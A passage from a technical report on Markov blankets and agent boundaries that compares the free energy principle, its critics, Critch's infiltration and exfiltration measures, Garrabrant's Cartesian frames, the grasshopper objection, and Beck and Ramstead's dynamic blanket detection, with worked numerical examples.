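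The blanket's current state no longer contains the information about what influenced both sides earlier. The same can happen with real sense organs and membranes, because they also change. A path blanket avoids this problem, but it requires a complete record of the blanket's history. It also follows almost directly from how the parts are connected, so if we already know that inside and outside interact only through certain channels, we learn little more by finding a path blanket there. A steady-state blanket would be a more surprising discovery, but it is harder to get.

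### What the critics proved

In his early papers, Friston described the missing couplings as if they amounted to a Markov blanket. In his 2019 monograph, *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, he claimed that the missing couplings imply a blanket. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither implies the other.

The first counterexample has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. Each variable decays towards zero at rate 1, and each coupling that Friston's equations allow has strength −2/3. The equations allow no direct coupling between the external and internal variables, but in the steady state these two still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active variables. This dependence is small, around 0.02 bits, but an exact blanket would have none. If we hold one coupling fixed and vary another, the dependence disappears only at a few particular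 values, so such failures are not rare. In a second example, the internal and external variables do influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, chosen so that the dependence cancels and the steady state has an exact blanket.

We can't infer a wiring diagram from a steady-state blanket, or the reverse. For example, if an engineer found that a system's inside and outside were independent given its sensors and motors, another channel between them could still exist.

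Biehl and colleagues also criticised the step from blankets to inference. In 2013, Friston claimed that one can always find a belief, depending only on the internal state, for which the system's motion decreases F. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems with both the missing couplings and a steady-state blanket for which no such belief exists. Even when one exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct probabilities. Friston's later versions attach the belief to the *most likely* internal state given the blanket. The counterexamples don't apply to these versions, but the most likely internal state is a function of the blanket state, so it can't carry more information about the outside than the blanket does. Biehl and colleagues therefore doubt that the internal states, rather than the blanket, encode the belief. They say their results don't rule out the general idea or affect models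 that assume an agent minimises free energy.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how common these failures are in the simplest systems the theory could apply to, linear equations with noise and weak couplings. If the couplings are weak enough that we can ignore the product of any two, a steady-state blanket follows. When we include those products, the blanket leaks. To calculate the leak, we multiply how strongly each sensory state affects the outside by how strongly it affects the inside, do the same for each active state, and add the results. The coin example leaks for the same reason, since B drives both sides.

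The leak vanishes if the terms happen to cancel. It also vanishes at this level of accuracy if influence runs one way around a loop, from the outside to the senses, the inside, action and back to the outside. But stronger couplings generally bring the leak back unless they are symmetric, meaning that each state affects another exactly as strongly as it is affected in return.

Pearl's rule about parents and children assumes a graph without loops, but an organism and the surroundings it acts on form a loop. Aguilera and Buckley (2022) argue in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* that the intuition behind blankets comes from networks that have no loops and don't represent time.

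The derivation of the free energy principle also requires conditions on circulation. We can split the motion of a system like Friston's into a part that pushes it towards more probable states and a part, called *solenoidal* flow, that carries it around among equally probable ones. A system in thermodynamic equilibrium has no solenoidal flow, but living things are not in equilibrium. Aguilera and colleagues found that removing the solenoidal couplings between the four kinds of state required symmetric interactions between agent and environment, which organisms do not generally have. Biehl and colleagues had already shown that removing such couplings, combined with the missing direct couplings, leaves an odd chain in which the senses no longer affect the inside directly and actions no longer affect the outside directly.

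A further objection is that a system's average motion can misrepresent its behaviour. Friston's result describes the average motion over all the occasions on which the blanket is in a given state, regardless of how the system got there. Aguilera and colleagues give a two-variable system that spirals in towards a resting point, while its average motion, calculated this way, points away from that point. This is a problem for calling the dynamics inference, but a system whose average motion is misleading in this way could still have a valid blanket.

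### From small systems to large ones

Friston objected that linear equations describe living systems poorly, so Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) tested two nonlinear systems in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*. They measured the conditional mutual information between inside and outside given the blanket, which is zero exactly when the blanket screens off the inside from the outside.

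One test used two coupled Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour. Each system affects the other through only one of its variables. Friston and colleagues had earlier reported a blanket in this system after approximating its long-run distribution with a bell-shaped one, but they had not claimed that the true distribution had a blanket. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues estimated the true distribution from ten million simulated trajectories and found that the remaining variables of the two systems still shared information given the coupling variables. When they disconnected the systems, this shared information fell to nearly zero.

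The other test was an Ising model, a network of switches that tend to align with, or against, the switches that influence them. This one had only six switches, which made it possible to calculate its distribution exactly. The model had a perfect blanket when its couplings were symmetric and it settled into equilibrium, but not when its couplings were random and asymmetric. Among ten thousand random versions, the leak across the blanket tended to be larger in those further from equilibrium.

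Supporters of the free energy principle have conceded part of this. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), a reply to Biehl and colleagues, Friston and two co-authors identify solenoidal couplings that must be absent if missing direct coupling is to go with a blanket. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that missing coupling does not guarantee a blanket and derive exactly when it does. Their main result concerns systems whose long-run distribution is Gaussian, or bell-shaped. If internal and external states have no direct coupling, then they are independent given everything else exactly when a certain sum is zero. Each term multiplies a solenoidal coupling of the external state with some other state by that other state's statistical dependence on the internal one. (Heins also co-wrote the paper on the Lorenz and Ising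 systems.)

This sum tends to be zero in a large system where each part interacts only with its neighbours. Most of the couplings and most of the dependences are then zero, and two long lists that are mostly zeros rarely have non-zero entries in the same places, so their products tend to vanish. Heins and Da Costa therefore expect blankets to be common in such systems, but they leave open whether realistic models of organisms meet these conditions.

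Sakthivadivel relaxes the definition as well. A *weak* Markov blanket tolerates some leakage as long as the variables that matter for the system's survival stay separate over the timescale of interest. A cell constantly exchanges water and other molecules with its surroundings, but this fast traffic can average out while the slower properties that make it a cell remain stable. Sakthivadivel measures the leakage with a *blanket index* built from Heins and Da Costa's sums, which is zero for an exact blanket. For a given pair of internal and external states in a system with n variables, the probability that the index exceeds a fraction ε of its largest possible value is less than

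2e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

This bound falls exponentially as n grows. With ε = 0.1, it is above 1 for 101 variables, so it gives no information, but for 1,001 variables it is about 1.3%.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Sakthivadivel treats the terms in the sum as independent, bounded random quantities that average zero, and argues that couplings in large systems with many timescales will behave this way. He grants that these could fairly be called a more particular class of complex systems rather than physical systems in general. The index's largest possible value grows with n, so the leak can shrink as a fraction of that maximum without getting smaller itself. For example, if a thousand terms are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 32 in size, which is only about 3% of the maximum but larger than the typical sum of ten such terms, about 3. To make the leak itself small,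 most terms must be close to zero, which again requires the assumption that interactions are local.

Some of the theorem's users describe it more confidently. Critics had argued that the free energy principle needs blankets, so it doesn't apply to some interesting systems that have none. Ramstead accepts this logic but denies that such systems are common, citing Sakthivadivel's proof that essentially all systems have blankets "in the appropriate sense" as their dimension increases. He also thinks that weak blankets may help with boundaries that keep changing, such as a candle flame's. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) likewise limits the critics' examples to small systems, holding that blankets are rare in those but ubiquitous in large ones.

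The critics' experiments can't refute the idea that high dimensionality guarantees blankets, because their nonlinear systems have only six variables. Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and call the idea a speculation. But the remaining claim is weaker than Friston's original one. A large system probably has approximate blankets if its interactions are sparse in the right way, and biologists would have to measure whether a given organism's interactions are. Anyone who uses an approximate blanket as an agent's boundary also has to decide how many bits of leakage to allow, and over what timescale.

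## A definition that combines both, and how to translate between them

Critch combines the two traditions. Like Garrabrant, he describes the world by coordinates, some on the agent's side and some on the environment's. Like Friston, he asks whether the inside and the outside affect each other only through the variables between them. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines a living system as a part of the world that meets three conditions. First, it has a boundary that approximately separates its interior from everything else. Second, the boundary has active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry it inward. Third, the boundary and the interior together make decisions in a way that keeps all three conditions true, including this third one.

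### Four coordinates and four missing arrows

Critch starts with a set W of possible states of the whole world, each describing one moment in full detail. Time moves in steps, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state given the present one. The past affects the future only through the present, so the world is a Markov chain. Adding a probability for each starting state gives every possible history a probability. Critch says he is knowingly leaving out relativity and quantum mechanics, but he doesn't think this makes the concept useless.

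He then describes each state by four coordinates:

W ↔ V × A × P × E

V is the interior (the "viscera"), A is the active boundary, P is the passive boundary and E is the environment. They correspond to Friston's internal, active, sensory and external states. Combinations of their values match the states of the world one-to-one, so the four coordinates are a true factorization of the world, which a Cartesian frame doesn't have to be. The coordinates don't have to be regions of space.

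Write V′ for the value of V one step later, and likewise for the others. Critch allows most influences from one step to the next, but four must be absent:

- E on V′
- E on A′
- V on P′
- V on E′

The outside can then reach the inside only by first changing P, and the inside can reach the outside only by first changing A. A thermostat breaks the first condition if a draught trips its relay directly, and the second if the draught moves the heater's valve. It breaks the third if the relay warms the sensor beside it, even though nothing has left the casing, and the fourth if the relay's heat warms the room.

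Friston's equations lack the same four influences. In the simplest version that Friston and colleagues give, external states influence only sensory states and internal states influence only active states. Friston also requires a steady-state blanket, and *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* restricts the principle to systems that meet both conditions. Critch requires only that the four influences be absent. In the earlier example of a repeated coin toss that drives both sides, V and E share 0.32 bits even when we know the present toss. But once we know that toss, neither helps us predict the other's next value, so the boundary is perfect by Critch's standard.

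### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch expects real systems to meet these conditions only approximately, so he measures how far they fall short using conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which is the number of bits X and Y still share once we know Z.

Infiltration = I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

Infiltration is how much better we could predict the interior and its next action if we could see the environment in addition to the whole organism. Exfiltration is how much better we could predict the environment and the next perception if we could see the interior in addition to everything else.

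For example, suppose a room is cold or warm at random, with equal probability, at each step. The thermostat's reading shows the room's state one step ago, so it gives no information about the room now. The relay copies the reading with probability 0.8, and a draught makes it copy the room instead with probability 0.2. Suppose the reading is cold. If the room is cold, the relay always goes to its cold setting. If the room is warm, the relay goes to its warm setting with probability 0.2. Someone who can't see the room therefore gives the warm setting a probability of 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Someone who can see the room has no uncertainty when it is cold and 0.72 bits when it is warm, or 0.36 bits on average. Infiltration is the difference, 0.11 bits per step.

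Without the draught, infiltration would be zero, however closely the relay followed the reading, because influence through the sensor doesn't count as a leak. If the relay always copied the room, it would be one bit.

Each formula covers a single step. Critch combines the steps with an average, a discounted average or a maximum, but doesn't specify which to use. The choice can make a large difference. For example, a boundary that leaks one bit at one step in a thousand has an average infiltration of 0.001 bits and a maximum of 1 bit.

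Ordinary screening-off has no direction. If B screens off V from E, it also screens off E from V. Infiltration and exfiltration can differ, though. A scanner that reads someone's thoughts raises exfiltration, while a device that stimulates her brain directly raises infiltration. Garrabrant, commenting on the post, said that he had been treating the two directions symmetrically and that Critch had shown him how important a mistake this was. (Both measures can also mislead when some variables determine others exactly.)

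### The decision rule

A decision rule, for Critch, is any function that takes the present values of V, A and P and gives probabilities for V′ and A′:

r(v′, a′ | v, a, p)

The environment has a counterpart, the *situation rule*, which gives probabilities for P′ and E′ from the present values of A, P and E:

s(p′, e′ | a, p, e)

A decision rule does not take E as an input, so it can describe the system perfectly only if E has no direct effect on V′ or A′. Critch states as a corollary that if some rule has zero error at every step, infiltration is zero.

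If we measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the two measures Critch suggests, the smallest average error any decision rule can achieve equals the infiltration exactly. The only rule that achieves it averages the true probabilities over the possible states of the environment. In the thermostat example, this rule is "copy the reading nine times in ten". Its error is 0.15 bits when the reading matches the room and 0.06 bits when it doesn't, which averages to 0.11. Infiltration therefore measures the part of a system's behaviour that no description in terms of its own perceptions, actions and interior can capture.

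A rule's accuracy does not depend on whether the decisions it describes are good, so a rule that perfectly describes an animal's bad decisions has zero error. Critch's rules can maximise expected utility, choose an option that is good enough, or do neither.

The last condition, self-perpetuation, requires one rule to fit over a stretch of time. The rule is chosen from a family, such as all the rules that a neural network could implement with different weights. If one rule fits well throughout an interval, infiltration must be small during that time, and the system's own actions can't have made the rule inaccurate. "Fly towards the light" might describe a moth well for weeks, but not over an interval that includes the moth's flight into a candle. The system can still learn under a fixed rule, because V includes memory and the rule can specify how memories change behaviour. Critch applies the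 same test to the situation rule. If that keeps fitting too, the environment is hospitable, and he suggests this as a definition of a niche.

The decision rule also helps Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. He imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material enters each of them, but if Bailey's own decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up, Alex hasn't violated Bailey's boundary. The number of bits that got in isn't enough to identify a violation, because it doesn't show whether the organism's own rule led it to open up.

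### How Critch compares his definition with the others

Critch describes his formalism as a lot like a Cartesian frame extended over time, except that he divides what Garrabrant calls the agent into a boundary and viscera. He also avoids the word "agent", because many living systems are not very agentic.

Critch's diagram is nearly identical to one in a 2022 textbook on active inference by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, which he found after finishing his second draft. His decision rule also predicts the same two coordinates, the internal and active states, that *On Bayesian Mechanics* together calls "autonomous" because external states don't influence them. Friston's school interprets the motion of these states as inference, while Critch interprets it as a decision. He prefers to build on Pearl's causal graphs because he finds Friston unclear about what counts as a decision, an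 inference or an action.

He finds the similarities encouraging, but thinks it is a crucial mistake to assume that a living system minimises free energy. He has three objections:

- Many organisms settle for good enough and don't optimise.
- The assumption overlooks bargains by which organisms could save energy together and spend it on other goals.
- Organisms probably exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, and not because they minimise surprise.

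The second objection seems to treat free energy as the energy an organism burns. Friston's variational free energy is a statistical quantity, which we measured in bits, so the objection fails unless someone shows how the two are connected. The first objection is fair against a model that has minimisation built in. It is weaker against the principle, since Friston and his co-authors claim only that a persisting thing "can be construed as" performing inference, and that description might also fit an organism that settles for good enough.

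The third objection reflects a real difference. Someone who emigrates at forty meets sights and sounds that were very improbable in her earlier life, yet her way of making decisions may survive the move. If it does, she persists under Critch's definition, and no further argument is needed. A defender of the free energy principle would have to say that the new country was always among her typical states, or that she is settling into a new set of them.

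### Partitions, factorizations and thick frames

Garrabrant agreed with most of Critch's post, including that an agent should see its decisions as interventions on its own boundary. He disagreed with dividing the boundary into two separate parts, A and P, because some features depend on both sides. The pressure in a handshake, for example, depends on both hands. Garrabrant would let the parts overlap, with one containing all the information that flows from the viscera and the other all the information that flows from the environment. Critch replied that each feature could be assigned to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among joint causes. Garrabrant found this a little too approximate, because some features might belong to both sides or to neither.

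His longer reply, *Boundaries vs Frames*, distinguishes a "boundary", which partitions the objects into inside and outside, from a "frame", which factors the states. Every boundary gives a frame, but some frames don't come from a boundary. For example, two cells that are each on or off can be described by a pair of yes-or-no questions in three ways, and only the pair "Is the left on?" and "Is the right on?" comes from separating the cells.

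Critch accepted the distinction but proposed calling the two operations "partition" and "factorization", and using "boundary" for what separates the sides in either case. A boundary could then be a *part* when objects are divided into inside, boundary and outside, or a *factor* when states are described as V × B × E. He also suggested renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations", but Garrabrant saw little benefit in the change and kept the old name.

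The frames so far are *thin*, with nothing between the inside and the outside. Garrabrant thinks Critch needs *thick* ones, in which the boundary belongs to both sides. Suppose two rooms share a door. Let v be 1 if the lamp in the left room is on, b be 1 if the door is open, and e be 1 if the lamp in the right room is on. The left room's state is the pair (v, b) and the right room's is (b, e). Each pair has four possible values, which makes 16 combinations, but only eight are possible because b must be the same in both pairs. The table lists each possible world as v, b, e.

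| | Door shut, right lamp off | Door shut, right lamp on | Door open, right lamp off | Door open, right lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left lamp off, door shut** | 000 | 001 | – | – |
| **Left lamp on, door shut** | 100 | 101 | – | – |
| **Left lamp off, door open** | – | – | 010 | 011 |
| **Left lamp on, door open** | – | – | 110 | 111 |

Each state of the door gives a complete 2 × 2 block, in which every state of the left lamp can occur with every state of the right one. Garrabrant says that the boundary screens off the inside from the outside. Independence in this sense depends on which combinations are possible, not on their probabilities. In a thin frame the boundary has only one possible state, so a single block fills the whole table.

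The full table isn't a Cartesian frame, because a frame needs a world for every pair and half the table's cells are empty. We can get a frame by fixing the door, which leaves one block, or by giving the door to one side. If the left room controls the door, the rows are the four values of (v, b), the columns are the two values of e, and all eight cells are full. Critch's split of a boundary into active and passive halves assigns control in the same way. At each step the organism's side sets V′ and A′, the environment's side sets P′ and E′, and every combination is a possible next state.

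### From a blanket to a frame

Critch devotes one paragraph to frames and doesn't work out the translation. The derivation in the rest of this section is original to this report, and neither Critch nor Garrabrant has endorsed it.

To make the comparison, we need a frame that extends over time. The last post in Garrabrant's sequence, *Time in Cartesian Frames*, gives an example. Yosef and Zoe choose the digits of a three-digit binary number in order, with Yosef picking the first and third and Zoe the second. Each of Yosef's options is a whole policy. He has two choices for the first digit and four ways to make the third depend on the second, which gives eight rows. Zoe has four columns, one for each way her digit can depend on his first. Yosef can't observe the second digit in this frame, because in the column where Zoe copies him, his own choice determines it. He can observe it once we move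 his first choice to the environment's side. The new frame has four columns and 16 rows, one row for each way the third digit can depend on the first two. Garrabrant proves that as time passes in this way, an agent never gains control and never loses the ability to observe.

Critch's decision rule is also a policy, so it can serve as a row, and a situation rule can serve as a column. If the four influences are missing, and separate noise acts on the two sides, the probability of each next state is a product:

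r(v′, a′ | v, a, p) · s(p′, e′ | a, p, e)

If we start from a given state and apply this repeatedly, we get a probability for every history. We can put that distribution in the cell for r and s, because Garrabrant and colleagues let the "worlds" of a frame be any set and occasionally use utilities as worlds.

The condition about noise is necessary. Suppose a power surge that can't be predicted from the present state sometimes hits the relay and the room's lights at once. Infiltration and exfiltration can both be zero, because neither side's present state helps to predict the other's next one. But the relay and the lights fail together, and no product of two separate rules reproduces that. A leak causes the same problem, as with the draught in the thermostat example, where no cell of the frame contains what actually happens.

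Even when the product is exact, it gives a frame with only one row and one column, because the blanket describes only the rule the system follows and the situation it is in. Like the bystander with a single option, an agent with one row controls nothing and trivially observes everything. To get a useful frame, we have to add alternative decision rules as rows, and alternative situations as columns if we want more than one.

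For a relay that responds only to a cold or warm reading, there are four deterministic rules: copy the reading, invert it, always on, and always off. If we watched the thermostat for a year, we would see it copy the reading but learn nothing about whether the other three rules are options. They are options for an engineer who can rewire it, but arguably not for the thermostat on the wall.

Critch uses his family of rules as a set of hypotheses about how the system behaves, and an observer looks for the one that fits. Using the same family as the rows of a Cartesian frame would make the rules the agent's options. That requires claiming that the system could have followed the other rules, and no amount of fitting supports that claim.

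Noise might seem to supply the missing options. If B is an exact blanket, then

Pr(v, e | b) = Pr(v | b) · Pr(e | b)

and the left side is above zero exactly when both factors on the right are. So for each state of the blanket, every interior state that sometimes occurs goes with every outside state that sometimes occurs. Any exact blanket therefore gives complete blocks like those in the table of the two rooms. But the rows of these blocks are states in which we might find the interior. A relay that sticks one time in ten gets a row for sticking, and sticking isn't something the thermostat can choose to do.

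### From a frame to a blanket

Go back to the woman with four umbrella policies, and suppose it rains half the time, whatever she chooses. How much information does her umbrella carry about the weather? The answer depends on how often she picks each row:

| How she chooses | Bits shared by umbrella and rain |
|---|---|
| Each of the four rows equally often | 0 |
| "Umbrella" half the time, "umbrella only if rain" half the time | 0.31 |
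| Always "umbrella only if rain" | 1 |

The frame is the same in all three cases, so it can't by itself support any claim about screening-off. We also need a joint probability distribution over its rows and columns, and worlds detailed enough to contain the blanket. To claim that her view from the window screens off her umbrella from the rain, we'd need worlds that specify the view, and the four umbrella worlds don't.

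Thick frames need probabilities as well. All eight worlds of the two rooms can be possible even if the lamps match 90% of the time, whether the door is open or shut. The blocks are then complete, so the door satisfies Garrabrant's condition. But the lamps still share 0.53 bits of information given the state of the door, so the door is not a Markov blanket.

Suppose the rows are decision rules and the columns are situation rules, and we draw one of each independently. This is enough to make the record of the boundary over time a path blanket, even for someone who doesn't know which rules we drew, because the probability of a whole history factors into a part for the inside and a part for the outside. Critch's infiltration may still be above zero. If the room retains warmth from earlier steps, that warmth is evidence of how the thermostat behaved then, and so of which rule the thermostat follows.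 The warmth adds no such information if V records the decision rule, as the wiring of a real relay would.

Independence between rows and columns is a strong assumption, and Garrabrant and colleagues mention a case where it fails. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take an opaque box alone or with a second box that holds a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that one. The usual table has two rows for her choice and two columns for whether the large sum is there, and each of the four cells contains a world. If she takes one box half the time and the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the row and column have 0.92 bits of mutual information, although nothing passes between her and the box when she chooses.

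The table is the same no matter how accurate the predictor is. To describe the case with a blanket, we have to include the time when the predictor learned about her. If it studied her past conduct, the information came out through A, and exfiltration can be zero. If it scanned her brain, the information bypassed A, and the scan counts as exfiltration.

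## Boundaries that move or change their parts

A thermostat stays on its wall, so the same variables can describe its inside for years. Animals are harder to describe this way because they move. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), Abram Demski gives an argument, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, that a Markov blanket can't pick out an agent whose path depends on what it senses.

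Eisenstat starts from a causal graph that resembles physics. Each node is the contents of one small region of space at one moment, and arrows run from it to nearby regions at the next moment. A structural blanket is a set of nodes that cuts this graph into an inside and an outside. We can draw a blanket around an agent that sits still or moves at a speed and in a direction fixed in advance, because we know which nodes it will pass through. But if the agent turns left or right depending on a smell, no single set of nodes contains all of the agent and nothing else.

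### A grasshopper in three cells

*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, an imagined conversation that Demski commented on in draft, uses the example of a grasshopper that might hop in either of two directions. To put numbers on it, suppose the grasshopper sits in the middle of three cells and is hungry or full with equal probability. A light shines from the left or the right, also with equal probability, and the grasshopper hops towards it. There are then four equally likely outcomes:

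| Light | Cell 1 after the hop | Cell 3 after the hop |
|---|---|---|
| Left | hungry grasshopper | air |
| Left | full grasshopper | air |
| Right | air | hungry grasshopper |
| Right | air | full grasshopper |

If we say that cell 1 is the grasshopper, we are wrong half the time. If we choose both cells, we always include a cell of air, and if we choose neither, we always miss the grasshopper.

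Cells 1 and 3 are still conditionally independent given the light, although neither cell is the grasshopper. Each cell contains air with probability 1/2 and each kind of grasshopper with probability 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The two cells together have four equally likely states, or 2 bits. They therefore share 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit, which is the information about where the grasshopper went. Once we know the light, we know which cell contains air, so the cells share 0 bits.

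A Markov blanket is defined by the probabilities in the model, and the model includes both directions the agent could hop, so waiting to see which way it hops doesn't help us find its blanket. If we updated on everything that happened, we would know the value of every variable, so all the variables would be trivially independent and any set of nodes would count as a blanket.

Critch's measure of leaks also gives a wrong result if we tie his coordinates to places. Suppose we call cell 1 the interior and record nothing about its edges. Before the hop, the cell contains air. We are 1.5 bits uncertain about what it will contain next, and seeing the light and the middle cell would remove all of that uncertainty. Infiltration is therefore 1.5 bits, although nothing has entered the grasshopper. Critch doesn't require his coordinates to be places, so this is only an objection to choosing them badly.

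*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) had made a similar point about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. If a glider takes different paths in two possible histories, it occupies different cells in each. A set of cells is the same in every history, and only its values change. So we can't define gliders in general as sets of cells, even if a fixed set is a reasonable stand-in for some of them. The paper cautions that we can't be certain real organisms vary like this, since we observe only one history of the universe.

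### Variables that travel with the agent

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, replied that Eisenstat's argument applies only to structural blankets. A Markov blanket needs only some variable that makes two groups of variables independent. That variable can be a function of many nodes in the original graph rather than a node itself, such as "the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the grasshopper is".

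Suppose the air in cells 1 and 3 is warm or cold, independently and with equal probability. After landing, the grasshopper's skin matches the air around it nine times in ten, and a nerve inside it matches the skin nine times in ten. Air, skin and nerve form the same chain as the thermostat's room, reading and relay, as long as "air" means the air wherever the insect landed. The nerve and the air share 0.32 bits of information, and none given the skin. The skin also screens off the nerve from the light and from the temperatures of both cells. The fixed variable "temperature of cell 1" shares only 0.08 bits with the nerve, because the grasshopper is there only half the time.

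Demski withdrew his argument, marking the post "no longer endorsed" and writing that it had wrongly assumed a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. But he later said that the reply loses the causal properties Critch wants a boundary to have, which let us talk about inputs and outputs. Demski didn't see how to recover these properties if the blanket's variables have no connection to a causal graph.

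This is difficult because intervening on "the air wherever the grasshopper landed" is ambiguous. Suppose cell 1 is warm, cell 3 is cold, and the grasshopper is in cell 3. To make the air around it warm, we could heat cell 3 or carry the grasshopper to cell 1. The nerve would probably turn warm in either case, but only heating would leave cell 3 warm. Holding an ice cube against the thermostat's sensor was not ambiguous in this way. One commenter proposed fixing this by building a higher-level causal model and requiring each intervention in it to correspond consistently to interventions on the cells. Here we might stipulate that changing the air means changing the temperature without moving the insect. Such a model could restore inputs and outputs, but someone would have to construct it.

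Wentworth also raised an objection to his own side. If we don't know where the agent will be, we presumably don't know which function of the variables is its blanket, and if we do know the function, we must already have located the agent. Demski disagreed, because someone can know that skin temperature and lighting form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He is right about location, since in the three cells, "look in whichever cell isn't air" works without our knowing which way the grasshopper hopped. But if a leaf could blow into the other cell, we would also need to be able to tell leaves from grasshoppers, and the blanket doesn't supply that knowledge.

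Readers of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a post explaining Critch's definition, ran into the same problem. One argued that a good predictive model treats the grasshopper as an object with position as one of its properties, so a hop changes that property but not the boundary. The post's author asked how an AI system would find those properties.

### The flame objection

The grasshopper's parts move together when it hops, but a candle flame keeps its shape while the gas in it is continually replaced. Friston conceded in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* that his set-up doesn't easily accommodate particles that move away or get replaced, and named the flame as the standard example. He then assumed, for simplicity, that blankets are well defined over a suitable timescale.

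The same problem arises with living things. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* can replace its outer membrane in roughly four to ten minutes. If we defined its Markov blanket as a list of particular molecules, the blanket would disperse long before the organism died.

Raja, Valluri and colleagues argued in *The Markov Blanket Trick* (2021) that the free energy principle is just a way of using blankets to extend Bayesian inference to every domain. Ramstead replied in 2022 that their argument is valid but has a flawed premise, and that newer work on the free energy principle supports a response. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) cites Raja and colleagues for the objection that blankets can't describe flames. It answers that a blanket doesn't have to consist of the same matter over time. In a burning fuse, for example, the boundary can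 be the point where the temperature equals the ignition temperature. Different bits of fuse occupy that point as the flame advances, but the definition of the point doesn't change. The earlier *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* holds that a biological agent's blanket is neither unique nor stationary, and uses this to defend theories of embodied and extended cognition.

### Finding a blanket whose parts change

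Beck and Ramstead turned their answer into an algorithm. It takes measurements at many points over time, such as the temperature along a fuse, and looks for a few summary variables that describe an object's inside, boundary and environment. It also labels every point at every moment as inside, boundary or outside, which determines which summary variables the measurements at that point depend on. As the flame passes, the label of a point on the fuse changes from outside to boundary to inside, then back through boundary to outside.

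Two restrictions give the model the structure of a blanket. The inside and outside variables can't directly affect each other, which is the condition for a path blanket, and no point can switch directly between inside and outside. For example, suppose an inside point becomes a boundary point with probability 0.1 at each step, and a boundary point becomes an outside point with probability 0.2. The probability that an inside point is outside is zero after one step and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 after two.

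The second restriction would rule out our grasshopper's hop, because cell 1 goes from air to insect in a single step. We would have to model the hop in finer steps, so that the insect's surface enters the cell first. With that change, the algorithm does much of what Wentworth calls for in his reply, since its inside variable follows the object and its labels show where the object is.

In the general version of the model, the state of the boundary influences how the labels change, so what an object senses could affect where it goes. Eisenstat's argument is about this case. To make the computation manageable, Beck and Ramstead dropped the boundary's influence on the labels from the version they ran. That version can be used to infer from measurements where an object went, but it doesn't model how the object's senses affected its path.

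The labels alone don't determine what counts as an object, because every point at every moment has a blanket of some kind. Earlier work on the free energy principle added the requirement that an object keep the same parts. Beck and Ramstead argue that this requirement is too strict, because it excludes flames, and too loose, because it counts any stretch of the fuse as an object. They propose parsimony instead, which means choosing the labels that give the simplest description of how the whole system moves. They say this makes the labels useful for prediction but gives the labelled objects no special metaphysical status.

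The fuse simulation records fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 locations, giving 600 numbers at each moment, and the algorithm summarises their motion in roughly six dimensions. It scores each solution by a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the data, and this Bayesian method automatically penalises unnecessary complexity.

### What the algorithm found

Beck and Ramstead tested it on four simulated systems.

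Newton's cradle is a row of hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An earlier method with fixed blankets found one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls, on either side, as the object and the stationary balls as the environment. The boundary consisted of balls that briefly reached high speed in a collision, so most of the time no ball belonged to it. In the next most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary, the ball swinging on one side was the object, and the ball swinging on the other was the environment. Both solutions match ways people see the cradle, as one pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls.

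For the burning fuse, Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames, some steady, some irregular and some that went out. The usual solution labelled the flame as the object, with one part of the boundary at the front of the burning zone and another at the back. In an example where the flame went out, the object disappeared from the labels. But the inside variable mainly tracked the release of heat, and the environment's variable tracked the flame's position better. Some runs gave odder results, with the burned fuse behind the flame as the object and the hot region as its boundary, but these scored worse than the usual solution.

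In the Lorenz attractor, a single point follows a chaotic path around two lobes. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near the left lobe, "environment" near the right one, and "boundary" as it crossed between them. These labels may usefully describe phases in the point's history, but they don't separate an object from its surroundings, because the system contains only the point.

Particle Lenia is an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract and repel one another and can form something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels as they moved, which static blankets can't represent. However, the algorithm labeled the membrane as a new object when it grew rotating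 arms, which is the wrong result for a biologist who wants to follow one cell as it develops. The algorithm can therefore track changing parts, but it doesn't settle what makes something the same object over time.

All the evidence comes from simulations. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system and reported the run with the highest score. Reporting the best run is reasonable for a method that can get stuck on poor solutions, but it doesn't show how reliably the method would work on real data. They also warn that the current version is unreliable for prediction. Its equations are linear, so it treats nonlinear effects as noise, and without new measurements its labels soon become equally likely everywhere.

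They nevertheless claim that their simulations resolve the debate. The fuse example does show that a blanket can describe a travelling flame. But the algorithm assumes that a blanket exists, because the restrictions on direct influence are built into it. It finds a good description of that form but doesn't test whether inside and outside are independent given the boundary.

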